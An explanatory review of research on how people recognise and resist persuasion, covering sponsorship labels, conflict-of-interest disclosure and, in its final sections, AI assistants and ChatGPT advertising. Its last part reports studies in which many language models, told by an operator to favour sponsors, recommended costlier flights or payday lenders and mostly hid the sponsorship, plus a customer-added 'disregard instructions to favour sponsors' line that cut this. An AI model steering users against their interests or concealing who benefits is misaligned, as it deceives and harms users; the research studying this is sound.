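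The prompts that researchers use can also bias their results. Studies frequently use the one-sided reminders that Isaac and Grayson tested in *Priming skepticism*, and these reminders can themselves make people more sceptical. If many of the studies in a meta-analysis use them, pooling the results will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

Correlations pose another problem, even when the questions are neutral. People who notice an advertisement may like the brand less because they noticed it, or they may have looked for faults because they already disliked the brand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 readers like a jacket maker and rate it 6 out of 7, while another 100 dislike it and rate it 3. They all read an article that advertises the jacket maker, and nobody's rating changes. Twenty of the first group and 60 of the second say the article was an advertisement.

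| | Readers who like the brand | Readers who dislike it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it was an advertisement | 20 | 60 | 3.75 |
| Did not say so | 80 | 40 | 5.00 |

People who recognised the advertisement rate the brand 1.25 points lower, even though recognition had no effect on anyone. Wojdynski and Evans found that recognition went with less favourable evaluations, but they could only assign readers to see a label, not to notice it, so recognition may not have caused the difference.

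Random assignment solves part of the problem. If chance determines who receives a warning, people's earlier feelings about the brand should be about the same in both groups, so any later difference comes from the warning. But that difference may not come from recognition, because a warning may also annoy people, and a sponsorship label may make a company look honest as well as telling readers that someone paid.

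An experiment on labels can also make recognition look weaker than it is. Suppose that recognising an advertisement reduces its effect by 0.38 standard deviations, the figure from the forewarning studies, and that a label leads 17 per cent of readers to recognise it. The label would then reduce the advertisement's average effect by about 0.06 standard deviations, which a small experiment would easily miss. A researcher might conclude that people don't mind advertising, when most of them hadn't noticed that they were reading an advertisement. Anyone judging a label needs to know both how many people it alerts and how those people respond.

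Better studies would measure opinions without mentioning persuasion, ask about recognition afterwards in neutral terms, and include a group that is never asked about recognition. They would also compare honest tactics with dishonest ones, as Xiao and Benbasat did with recommenders.

### The call for better theory

In their review of thirty years of research, Isaac and Calder argue that the field has found effects that apply to traditional advertising but needs theories to explain them. They suggest looking at dual-processing theories, which distinguish quick, automatic judgments from slower ones that take effort.

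Such a theory would have to explain why distraction removes the effect of a warning, while the buyers at Main, Dahl and Darke's kiosk seemed to distrust a flattering clerk automatically. If that distrust is a habit, distraction should weaken people's resistance to new tactics but not their distrust of sales clerks. An experiment could test this by exposing the same distracted customers to both a new tactic and a flattering clerk.

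Isaac and Calder also want research to move beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, in which companies publish articles, videos and other material that people may want for its own sake. Most viewers of a television commercial know it is an advertisement before it begins, so studies of commercials mainly show what people do after they recognise persuasion. Many people never recognise persuasion in a useful article from a jacket maker or advice from a friend, so an estimate of how strongly they would resist it has to account for how few would think to resist.

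## Disclosing sponsorship and conflicts of interest

Regulators and professional bodies ask for disclosure in media, medicine and finance. Disclosure is meant to arouse the suspicion that a familiar format or a trusted source does not. For example, readers who would otherwise accept a useful article may resist it once they learn that a company paid for it.

To benefit from a disclosure, people have to notice it, understand what the other party wants, adjust their opinion by about the right amount, and act on that new opinion. Studies of sponsored media have mostly looked at whether people notice and understand. Studies of advisers have looked at how listeners respond to a disclosure and how advisers behave after making one.

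### What sponsorship labels change

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 data sets from 61 papers on disclosures such as "#spon" on Twitter or a notice of product placement on television. It included only studies that compared people who saw a disclosure with people who did not, so it leaves out Wojdynski and Evans's experiments, which compared labels with one another.

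The last column of the table converts each correlation into standard deviations, assuming that half of the participants saw a disclosure.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Understanding of persuasive intent | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.11 | 0.22 |
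| Credibility of the message or source | -0.13 | -0.27 |
| Attitude towards the brand | -0.11 | -0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | -0.02 | -0.05 |

Disclosure had more than twice as large an effect on what people knew as on what they thought of the brand. About 56 per cent of the time, a random reader who had not seen the label would like the brand more than one who had. The effect on intentions was too small to distinguish from zero, although the studies measuring it included more than 137,000 people.

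The effects are small partly because many people miss the label. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and found that awareness of disclosures was rather low, but that people who noticed one did use their persuasion knowledge. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between disclosure and recognition was 0.40 in samples limited to people who had noticed the disclosure and 0.21 in the others. People who notice labels may also be better at spotting advertising without them, so this gap probably overstates how much a more visible label would improve recognition.

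A label also relies on what people already know. The correlation between labels and recognition was 0.30 among adults but only 0.02 among children and adolescents. A child who doesn't know why a company would pay for a video gains little from being told that a company paid for it.

Plain wording made labels more effective. Labels that contained the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.42 with recognition, compared with 0.20 for other labels. Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade had a correlation of 0.45 with understanding, compared with 0.20 for those that did not, though only six results involved labels that mentioned this intent.

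### Recognising an advertisement and understanding its purpose

Eisend and colleagues then examined how a label affects people's memory and opinion of a brand. They used a path model, which sets out a proposed chain of steps and estimates how strongly each step is associated with the next, holding the others constant. The estimates can be read much like correlations.

The label increased recognition by 0.26 and directly increased understanding by 0.18. Recognition also increased understanding, by 0.29, since people who see that an article is an advertisement can then ask what it is for. The label's indirect effect on understanding through recognition was therefore 0.26 × 0.29, or about 0.08. Adding the direct effect of 0.18 gives a total effect of 0.26.

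Recognition and understanding each went with more resistance (0.33 and 0.37). Understanding also went with lower credibility (-0.26), as did resistance (-0.24). People who resisted the message or found it less credible liked the brand less, and understanding lowered their opinion by a further 0.19 that did not pass through either of these steps. The totals across all routes are:

| | Memory of the brand | Attitude towards the brand |
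|---|---|---|
| Recognition of advertising | 0.36 | -0.02 (not reliable) |
| Understanding of intent | 0.05 (not reliable) | -0.33 |

Recognising an advertisement made people remember the brand better without making them like it less. A label draws attention to the brand, which makes the name easier to remember. People did like the brand less when they understood that the content was meant to sell them something or change their minds. Eisend and colleagues connect this with flexible correction, in which people who infer that someone is trying to persuade them adjust their answers to limit the effect.

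The total of -0.02 combines two opposing effects. Recognition lowered attitudes by just under 0.10 through understanding (0.29 × -0.33). Its other routes raised them by just over 0.07, partly because people who remembered the brand better also liked it more. So if the man sees "advertisement" above "Why wool is back" and thinks no further, he may just remember the jacket maker's name. To think less of the company, he would have to consider what it wants him to believe about wool.

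These studies randomized who saw a label, but not who understood the intent behind the content, so existing dislike of a brand may explain part of the link. The measures of understanding also included suspicion of ulterior motives, which is partly a negative judgment. The evidence linking recognition to understanding comes from only four results, from 689 people.

Labels that mention persuasive intent offer a more direct test, because researchers can assign people to see them. If understanding that intent lowers people's opinions of the brand, these labels should lower them more than other labels do. Their correlation with brand attitude was -0.17, compared with -0.09 for other labels. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

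The effect of disclosure on brand attitudes also weakened over the years the studies covered, while its effects on recognition and understanding did not change. People may have become used to sponsorship and stopped minding it.

### Labels before and after the message

The timing of a disclosure can determine whether people correct their opinion of a brand. In *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?*, Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013) ran three experiments on subtle product placements, which made people remember brands better and like them more. Participants told to avoid being influenced corrected both their opinion of the brand and their answers about which brands they recalled. A simple disclosure of sponsorship had the same effect if it came after the placement. If it came before, participants corrected only their recall answers and liked the brand as much as people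 who had seen no disclosure.

A viewer who reads at the start of a film that it contains product placement has not yet formed a reaction to correct. When someone later asks what she thinks of the hero's car, she may not connect her liking for it with the notice. If she reads the notice just before the question, she can easily make the connection and lower her rating.

The pooled results show a similar pattern. Disclosures after the content correlated at -0.35 with brand attitude, compared with -0.05 for all others, and at -0.42 with credibility, compared with -0.01. However, Eisend and colleagues had only 15 to 17 results for late disclosures on each outcome, and the studies also differed in ways other than timing.

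Early warnings worked in the forewarning experiments, but listeners there could prepare replies to a speech, whereas viewers who see a car placed in the background of a film have no argument to answer.

Late disclosures may also seem more effective in experiments than they are in everyday life. Participants rate the brand soon after the disclosure, while a viewer may not buy a car for months. Research on the sleeper effect found more delayed persuasion when people learned of a reason to doubt the message after receiving it, so a correction made at the end of a film may wear off before the viewer visits a showroom.

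Correcting an opinion also takes effort. *Brand placement disclosure effects on persuasion* reports two experiments in which disclosures increased resistance and reduced persuasion among viewers whose self-control was not depleted. Disclosures may therefore work less well for the many people who watch television when they are tired.

### What advisers do after a disclosure

An adviser has a conflict of interest when professional duties diverge from personal interests, as when a doctor prescribes a drug whose maker pays her. Disclosing the conflict can lead the adviser to change the advice, whereas labeling an article as sponsored leaves its text the same. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when advisers know that their listeners have been warned.

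Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students, divided into advisers and estimators, estimated the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for the estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was too high.

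Some advisers with this conflict wrote on report forms that disclosed it in large, bold, underlined type right below their suggestion. The rest used forms that did not mention it. All advisers also wrote down their own best estimate and could earn money for its accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they told others.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's own estimate |
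|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average, and even advisers with no conflict guessed too low. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.68 more than those with no conflict, and advisers who disclosed their conflict suggested another $4.00 on top of that, which roughly doubled the distortion.

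An estimator who read the warning had to subtract $4 more than one who didn't to reach the same figure. If the warning led him to subtract only $2 more, his estimate would still be $2 higher than if nobody had warned him. Cain and colleagues found that people generally do not discount biased advice enough, even after disclosure.

They offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour and examined them further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and raises the figure to compensate. In moral licensing, the adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. Strategic exaggeration requires only a financial motive, but moral licensing is more worrying in a profession with high standards because it weakens the conscience that had kept advisers honest.

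### Why listeners discount too little

To discount correctly, a listener has to know how strongly the incentive tempts this particular adviser. Cain argues that most people also mistake conflicts of interest for deliberate corruption, when much of the bias is unintentional. A patient who is sure her doctor would never lie may therefore see no reason to discount his advice. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, she has ruled out a reporting bias but not a knowledge bias. According to research Cain cites, many people accept that conflicts of interest may affect doctors in general, but few can imagine this of their own doctor.

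Even a suspicious listener may find it hard to ignore a number. People's estimates tend to drift towards whatever figure they have just considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. Some read that the figures were random, and the rest a vague warning of the kind that firms use. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the disclosures made no significant difference.

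In another study that Cain describes, a plaintiff's lawyer asked mock jurors for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, although the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. It would have been clear to the jurors, even without a disclosure, which side the lawyer represented.

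### Disclosure as a sign of honesty or expertise

A disclosure can also make an adviser seem honest, as it can with influencers. Cain cites research in which managers who released bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, mention that a client may think an adviser with a stake in a fund knows the fund well, and that patients may take a doctor's industry ties as a sign of expertise or professional standing. These clients and patients have noticed and understood the disclosure, but it gives them another reason to follow the advice.

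Sah and colleagues did not test the idea that disclosure makes advisers seem honest, and their experiments give it little support. People who received a disclosure generally did not rate their adviser as more honest than people who received none did. The advisers, however, thought their advice was more honest when they had disclosed. Moral licensing would predict this, since most of them were recommending the worse option.

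Listeners can also become too suspicious. Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 participants in which advisers gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. People thought worse of the adviser's character, even when they had enough information to see that the advice was good. Listeners learn from a disclosure that an adviser has a motive, but not whether the motive affected the advice.

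### Trusting advice less and following it more

A listener who recognises that advice is biased may still follow it. To study this, Sah and colleagues had one stranger advise another on choosing between two die-roll lotteries with prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. One lottery was clearly better, and 98 per cent of people in a pilot test for the first experiment preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest received a prize of their own only if the other person chose the worse lottery. Some had to disclose this in writing, and others had to keep quiet about it.

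In the first experiment, people who received bad advice trusted it less when the adviser disclosed the conflict (an average of 2.86 rather than 3.35 on a five-point scale). But they were also more uncomfortable turning it down (3.14 rather than 2.57) and more eager to help the adviser (3.44 rather than 3.03). The table shows the share of all choosers who took the worse lottery.

| Situation | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed by the adviser |
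|---|---|---|
| Small prizes, choice made in front of the adviser | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes, choice made in front of the adviser | 30% | 75% |
| One prize in each lottery known only to the adviser | 55% | 82% |
| Choice made after the adviser had left | 12% | 42% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser, then reconsidered alone | 21% | 41% |

Once an adviser says that she gains if the client buys a fund, the client may hear a request for a favour. Refusing may then seem unkind or imply that he thinks she is corrupt. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Some people similarly cross the street to avoid a beggar because they find it hard to refuse him face to face. The man in the shop could feel this pressure even more strongly with his friend standing beside him, since they will see each other again.

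Most of these choosers could see nearly all the prizes and didn't need advice to know which lottery was better. Disclosure could therefore do little to protect them from bad advice, but they learned from it that a stranger would lose out if they chose well. Disclosure could do more good when people depend on an adviser for the facts. However, more people also chose badly after disclosure in the lottery with a partly hidden prize, which is closer to that situation.

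Some choosers may also have been happy to give up a few dollars' worth of prizes to help someone. Sah and colleagues reject this explanation because choosers in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice after a disclosure and tended to like the adviser less, and because 43 per cent of those who followed a disclosing adviser's bad recommendation in public changed their minds once the adviser left. But private choosers still took the worse lottery more often after a disclosure, so either some of the generosity was genuine or the pressure lasted after the adviser was gone. The adviser would still learn the outcome days later, when a voucher did or did not arrive.

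These experiments provide only weak support for the finding that disclosure makes advice worse. In the first, 88 per cent of advisers who disclosed recommended the worse lottery, compared with 77 per cent of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In the experiment with private choices, disclosing advisers recommended it less often (64 per cent, compared with 76 per cent). An adviser who can only name one of two lotteries has less room to exaggerate than one who estimates the value of a jar of coins.

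### When disclosure helped

Disclosure put less pressure on people when it came from someone other than the adviser. In one experiment, 75 per cent took the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53 per cent when they read about it in their instructions. A further experiment also varied whether the adviser knew about the disclosure in the instructions. The share taking the worse lottery was 77 per cent after a personal disclosure, 60 per cent when the instructions revealed the conflict and the adviser knew this, and 43 per cent when the adviser did not know. Trust in the advice was about equally low in all three groups, so the difference came from how able people felt to act on their doubts.

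A sign by the till about the referral scheme would therefore probably help the man more than hearing about it from his friend, because he could decide against the jacket without seeming to accuse anyone. Going home before deciding would also help, as would being able to decline without facing the adviser. But these arrangements mainly limited the harm from disclosure. In every experiment that compared disclosure directly with silence, people who received the disclosure chose the worse lottery more often, even when they chose in private.

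Disclosure seems to work better when advisers face consequences for bad advice. Sah and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure reduced bias if listeners could impose sanctions, or if they dealt with the same adviser repeatedly and reputation mattered. They add that people are more likely to follow unconflicted advice when they can compare several opinions and see which advisers have a conflict.

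In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition deters only bias that clients eventually discover. Bias is easier to discover with a jar of coins, whose value can simply be revealed, than in medicine, where a patient may never learn whether another drug would have worked better.

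Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, similarly object to experiments that found disclosure effective, arguing that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes her own recommendation and can give medical reasons for it, so a patient who looks for signs of lying may find none.

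Sah and colleagues conclude that it is better to remove conflicts of interest where possible, or at least to make unbiased advice easier to get. Disclosure could help if clients used it to choose between advisers, because an adviser who lost business to competitors without conflicts would have a reason to give up the commission. The adviser could then disclose that they had no conflict.

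## What motives people attribute to AI assistants

A man asks the AI assistant on an outdoor shop's website for a warm jacket under £200. It recommends one, gives three reasons for choosing it and adds that the sleeves run long. If a shop assistant had told him this, he would have thought of her commission. The AI assistant earns no commission, and he doesn't ask who profits from the sale.

The tool hypothesis is one explanation for the man's lack of suspicion. People treat an AI assistant as a tool that carries out their request, as a calculator does. A tool has no interests of its own, so no ulterior motive comes to mind. The man trusted his friend because of their history together, but when he uses the assistant, he sees nobody whose motives he could question.

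A customer buying a jacket may be right that the shop's AI assistant has no interests, but he is wrong to assume that nobody else has an interest in its answer. The shop makes more money on some jackets than on others. It is also the operator, the company that runs the AI assistant and instructs it. It can put its wishes into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the underlying model receives before the customer's message and that the customer does not normally see. A human sales assistant has a motive of their own when they talk to the customer, whereas in the chat window the motive belongs to the shop and software does the talking.

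*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) points out that Friestad and Wright developed their model with human persuaders in mind. The paper proposes a model in which an AI system's information about itself, the user and the situation shapes how it persuades. Some of this information comes from training and some from prompts. To work out the purpose of a recommendation, the man would therefore have to guess at instructions he can't read.

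The strong reading of the tool hypothesis is that people believe AI assistants are neutral. The weaker reading is that people may know companies run AI assistants for profit, but don't think of it while asking one about jackets. A survey could refute the strong reading but not the weaker one, because asking people about AI companies' motives brings those motives to mind, much as Campbell and Kirmani's priming did.

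### Experiments on machines and motives

Suppose a man expects to pay £150 for a jacket, and either a clerk or an AI offers it for £180 or £120. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*, found that people respond better to an AI when an offer is worse than expected, and better to a person when it is better than expected. The researchers attribute this to the intentions people infer, since participants saw less selfishness behind a bad offer from an AI than from a person, and less kindness behind a good one.

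The results fit the tool hypothesis better than a general preference for machines, which should have helped the AI with both offers. A tool has no interests, so it can neither take advantage of a customer nor do them a favour. A shop could therefore attract less blame for a high price by having an AI announce it, even though someone at the shop set the price either way.

These experiments predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and they concern offers rather than advice. A customer can see that £180 is more than he expected, but he may never find out that a recommendation was poor. Garvey and colleagues also found that giving an AI humanlike features made its intentions seem stronger. Current AI assistants write fluently in the first person, so people might be more alert to motives behind their answers than these results suggest.

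Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the belief that machines are more trustworthy than people. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested it with 160 people who were making airline reservations. Participants were more likely to give their credit card details to an automated booking assistant than to a human one. Those who already had a strong belief in the heuristic disclosed more to the machine than those who didn't, but the two groups disclosed about the same amount to the human. However, trusting a system with a card number is different from trusting its advice, because a website can keep customers' data safe and still rank products by profit margin.

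Other research suggests that people don't treat computers only as tools. Vonschallen and colleagues describe the psychologist B. J. Fogg's argument that computers can act as persuasive social actors, for example by praising their users. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer. Participants who received praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance still felt better and thought more highly of the computer than those who received neutral feedback. They responded much like participants who believed the praise was sincere.

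In Campbell and Kirmani's terms, the flattered participants formed a pleasant first impression and did not correct it, even though they knew the praise meant nothing. People may therefore respond to a computer's friendliness as they would to a person's, but without looking for motives behind it as they would with a person. That would make a friendly AI assistant harder to resist than the tool hypothesis alone predicts.

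People may also follow AI assistants because they think the systems know a lot. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of personalised advertising in chatbot answers, warns that users may treat chatbots as an authoritative source of truth. People can believe in an assistant's expertise however much they distrust its motives. A man who thinks a shop's AI assistant draws on every jacket review ever written might follow its advice even while remembering that the shop runs it.

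Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling some users how the operator profits from a recommendation. Trust should fall among users who had never considered the profit and change little among those who had already taken it into account.

### Distrust of AI and the force of arguments

Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. This counts against the strong reading of the tool hypothesis, but people who distrust AI in general may be thinking of errors, privacy or jobs rather than of who profits from an answer.

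Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm aversion* that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A customer who has caught an AI assistant getting a sum wrong may start checking its arithmetic without ever asking why it recommends one jacket over another.

Boissin and colleagues (2025) present stronger evidence against the idea that AI persuades people because it seems neutral. Earlier research had found that conversations with an AI model could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and the model's apparent neutrality was one possible reason. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 participants each discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held with a model that argued against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert. Both groups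 became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant difference between them.

The study was large enough to detect a source effect of the usual size. If half the participants were in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.13 standard deviations, and Kumkale and colleagues found an immediate difference of 0.35 between credible and less credible sources. So telling people that their partner was an AI, as an identity label would, made little difference at most, and most of the persuasion probably came from the arguments.

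But the human expert in this study had nothing to sell, and participants had little reason to suspect either partner of an ulterior motive. The tool hypothesis compares an AI assistant with someone who earns a commission. A more direct test would be to describe the same partner to different participants as an AI, an independent expert or an employee of a company that gains if participants change their minds. Facts may also be more persuasive in a discussion of public events than in a shop, where customers often can't check what a salesperson says about a jacket's lining.

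Comparisons of how persuasive AI and people are don't show what motives people attribute to AI. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials and a later one of eight studies, both of which found AI models about as persuasive as humans. Vonschallen and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems were more persuasive than people. An AI model could match or exceed human persuasiveness by using better evidence or more personal messages, even if its audience never considered its motives.

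### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT had no advertisements to remind users of commercial interests until 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began testing them with logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026), OpenAI labels the ads as sponsored, shows them separately from ChatGPT's answers, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. Users could opt out by accepting fewer free messages a day.

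OpenAI says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026). Someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may see a mattress ad next to the answer, but by OpenAI's account the advertiser does not influence which mattress ChatGPT recommends.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the company's advertising reached an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

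A labelled ad beside an AI assistant's answer is more like a banner beside a news story than an article that a company has paid for. Users can recognise it by its position and label, and may ignore it for the same reason. According to Search Engine Journal, some early advertisers reported that people clicked on about 0.91 per cent of the ads they saw, compared with an average of 6.4 per cent for Google Search. This was not a controlled comparison, and people may also have ignored the ads because the ads didn't match what they wanted.

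OpenAI's incentive is less direct than a shop assistant's commission. Advertisers pay when people see or click on an ad, and OpenAI selects ads partly by what a user seems to intend, as Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* explains. The company therefore gains when people bring their shopping questions to ChatGPT and look at the ads beside the answers, and it can do so without favouring any advertiser in an answer. Users are wrong to think that nobody profits from their questions. If OpenAI's account is accurate, they would also be wrong to assume that a jacket maker had paid for a recommendation.

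Outsiders have trouble checking that account, and asking ChatGPT is a poor way to do it. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing. It answered that they were only being shown on mobile devices and produced a chart, but an OpenAI spokesperson said this was untrue. A suspicious customer in a shop can ask the sales assistant about her commission and watch how she reacts, whereas the reporter got a confident answer with no sign that it was wrong.

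In a survey of 1,085 US adults published by the polling company Ipsos in February 2026, 63 per cent agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less (27 per cent strongly and 36 per cent somewhat), while 24 per cent disagreed. According to Search Engine Journal, 52 per cent of respondents disagreed that ads would simplify shopping, and 36 per cent agreed.

These answers are evidence against the idea that people could never suspect an AI assistant. They fit the weaker reading of the tool hypothesis, because Ipsos supplied the motive in the question. Respondents predicted how they would react to ads they had just been told to imagine, which doesn't show whether they would think of advertising while reading a useful answer. Only just over half of US adults had tried an AI search tool. The question also didn't specify the kind of advertising, so people who imagined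 paid answers and people who imagined labelled boxes beside the answers could both have agreed.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an analysis published by the Brookings Institution in October, uses large-scale data to examine who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Whether users see ads is a separate question from whether they attribute a motive to the answers. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans see no ads, so they miss the most visible reminder that ChatGPT has advertisers.

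Ads could become harder to tell apart from answers as formats change. OpenAI began testing business-sponsored AI agents with selected US advertisers in September, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. OpenAI has not said that businesses will be able to pay to influence ChatGPT's own answers.

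The computer scientist Ryan Liu told Yashee in an interview for the Indian Express that people can generally recognize an ad on Instagram by the boundaries of the post, but that an ad in a chatbot's reply could be a single phrase or begin in the middle of a sentence. A user could then read a sponsor's words as part of the advice he had asked for.

### Models that an operator gives a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested what models do when an operator wants them to promote something. They asked 23 models to advise fictional customers of a flight-booking website who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. Each model had to recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. One cost between $500 and $699. The other cost between $1,200 and $1,500 and belonged to an airline that the system prompt named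 as a sponsor.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain this. The sponsored flight cost about $750 more on average. GPT-5.1 recommended it 50 per cent of the time, so a traveller who always followed its advice would pay about $375 more per trip than one who always took the cheaper flight.

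In another test, users described a money problem, such as being unable to pay for rent or a brother's insulin. The system prompt told the model to promote two payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Of the ten models with reported results, nine recommended a lender at least 60 per cent of the time. In a third test, users wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but some also recommended a sponsor.

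| | Recommended the sponsored flight | Recommended a study service | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 25% | 0–1% |

People can't safely judge how a model will behave on one task from how it behaves on another. GPT-5.1 never added a study service to its maths help, so a student might reasonably conclude that sponsors had no influence on it, but that conclusion would badly mislead him if he later asked it how to pay his rent. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the sponsored lenders, so a model can receive a sponsor's instructions without promoting a harmful product.

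Customers would often have had no sign of the sponsor's interest. In a further test, many models brought up the sponsored flight even though the customer had asked to book the cheaper one. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stops, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it but also almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, so a missing disclosure was a poor guide to how biased a reply was.

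The rate of concealment is uncertain because the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the replies. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests with different models and had three models classify the same 1,000 replies. One classified 5 per cent as concealing sponsorship, and the other two classified 33 and 34 per cent that way. The sponsored-flight rate also varied with the judging model, from 47 to 71 per cent.

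These were laboratory tests with no paying airlines or real customers. The researchers only suggested the sponsorship in the system prompt, although one version told the model to "try to guide customers" towards the sponsors, which makes the operator's wishes fairly plain. In some trials, the model could only name a flight, so it had no opportunity to mention a sponsor. The results show what an operator might get by asking, not that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers. They also can't show whether people would have noticed the influence or followed the advice, which requires experiments with people, such as the 2026 bookshop study.

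Later models can behave the same way. Maier and colleagues tested ten models with publicly available weights, along with two older OpenAI models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released in February and April 2026, recommended the sponsored flight 81 and 73 per cent of the time, the highest rates of the twelve.

Their result for payday lenders looks even more alarming but is less reliable. The two OpenAI models were counted as promoting a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models in 958 of 1,000. But Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning to avoid payday loans would count too. They estimate from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2 per cent. Even if none of those 30 was a warning, the true share of warnings among the counted replies could be as high as about 10 per cent.

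### Instructions in place of a commission

People who suspect a salesperson usually ask what the salesperson stands to gain, but this can be the wrong question to ask about an AI assistant. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, how much commission the booking website would earn and how wealthy the customer was. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the rate at which the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by 78 to 80 points.

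Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of models. Most responded to the customer's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. The man is therefore partly right about the AI assistant, because it doesn't push harder when the shop earns more, whereas a greedy clerk might. But the instruction to favour a sponsor can change what it recommends, even if the shop gains almost nothing from the sale.

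The models in Wu and colleagues' study also treated customers differently when they had to infer wealth. They recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to customers such as neurosurgeons and lawyers, and 49 per cent of the time to customers such as warehouse and fast-food workers. The purpose of the trip may explain some of the difference, because the wealthier customers were travelling for concerts, holidays and visits to friends, while the others had urgent family or work problems. A shopper who dresses down to get a better price knows that salespeople size up customers, but someone who mentions his job to an AI assistant may not realise that this could affect the price of the flight it recommends.

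The tool hypothesis also assumes that an AI assistant carries out the user's request, but whether it does can depend on how the user phrases it. Maier and colleagues kept the operator's sponsorship instruction and added one of four short instructions to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
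|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
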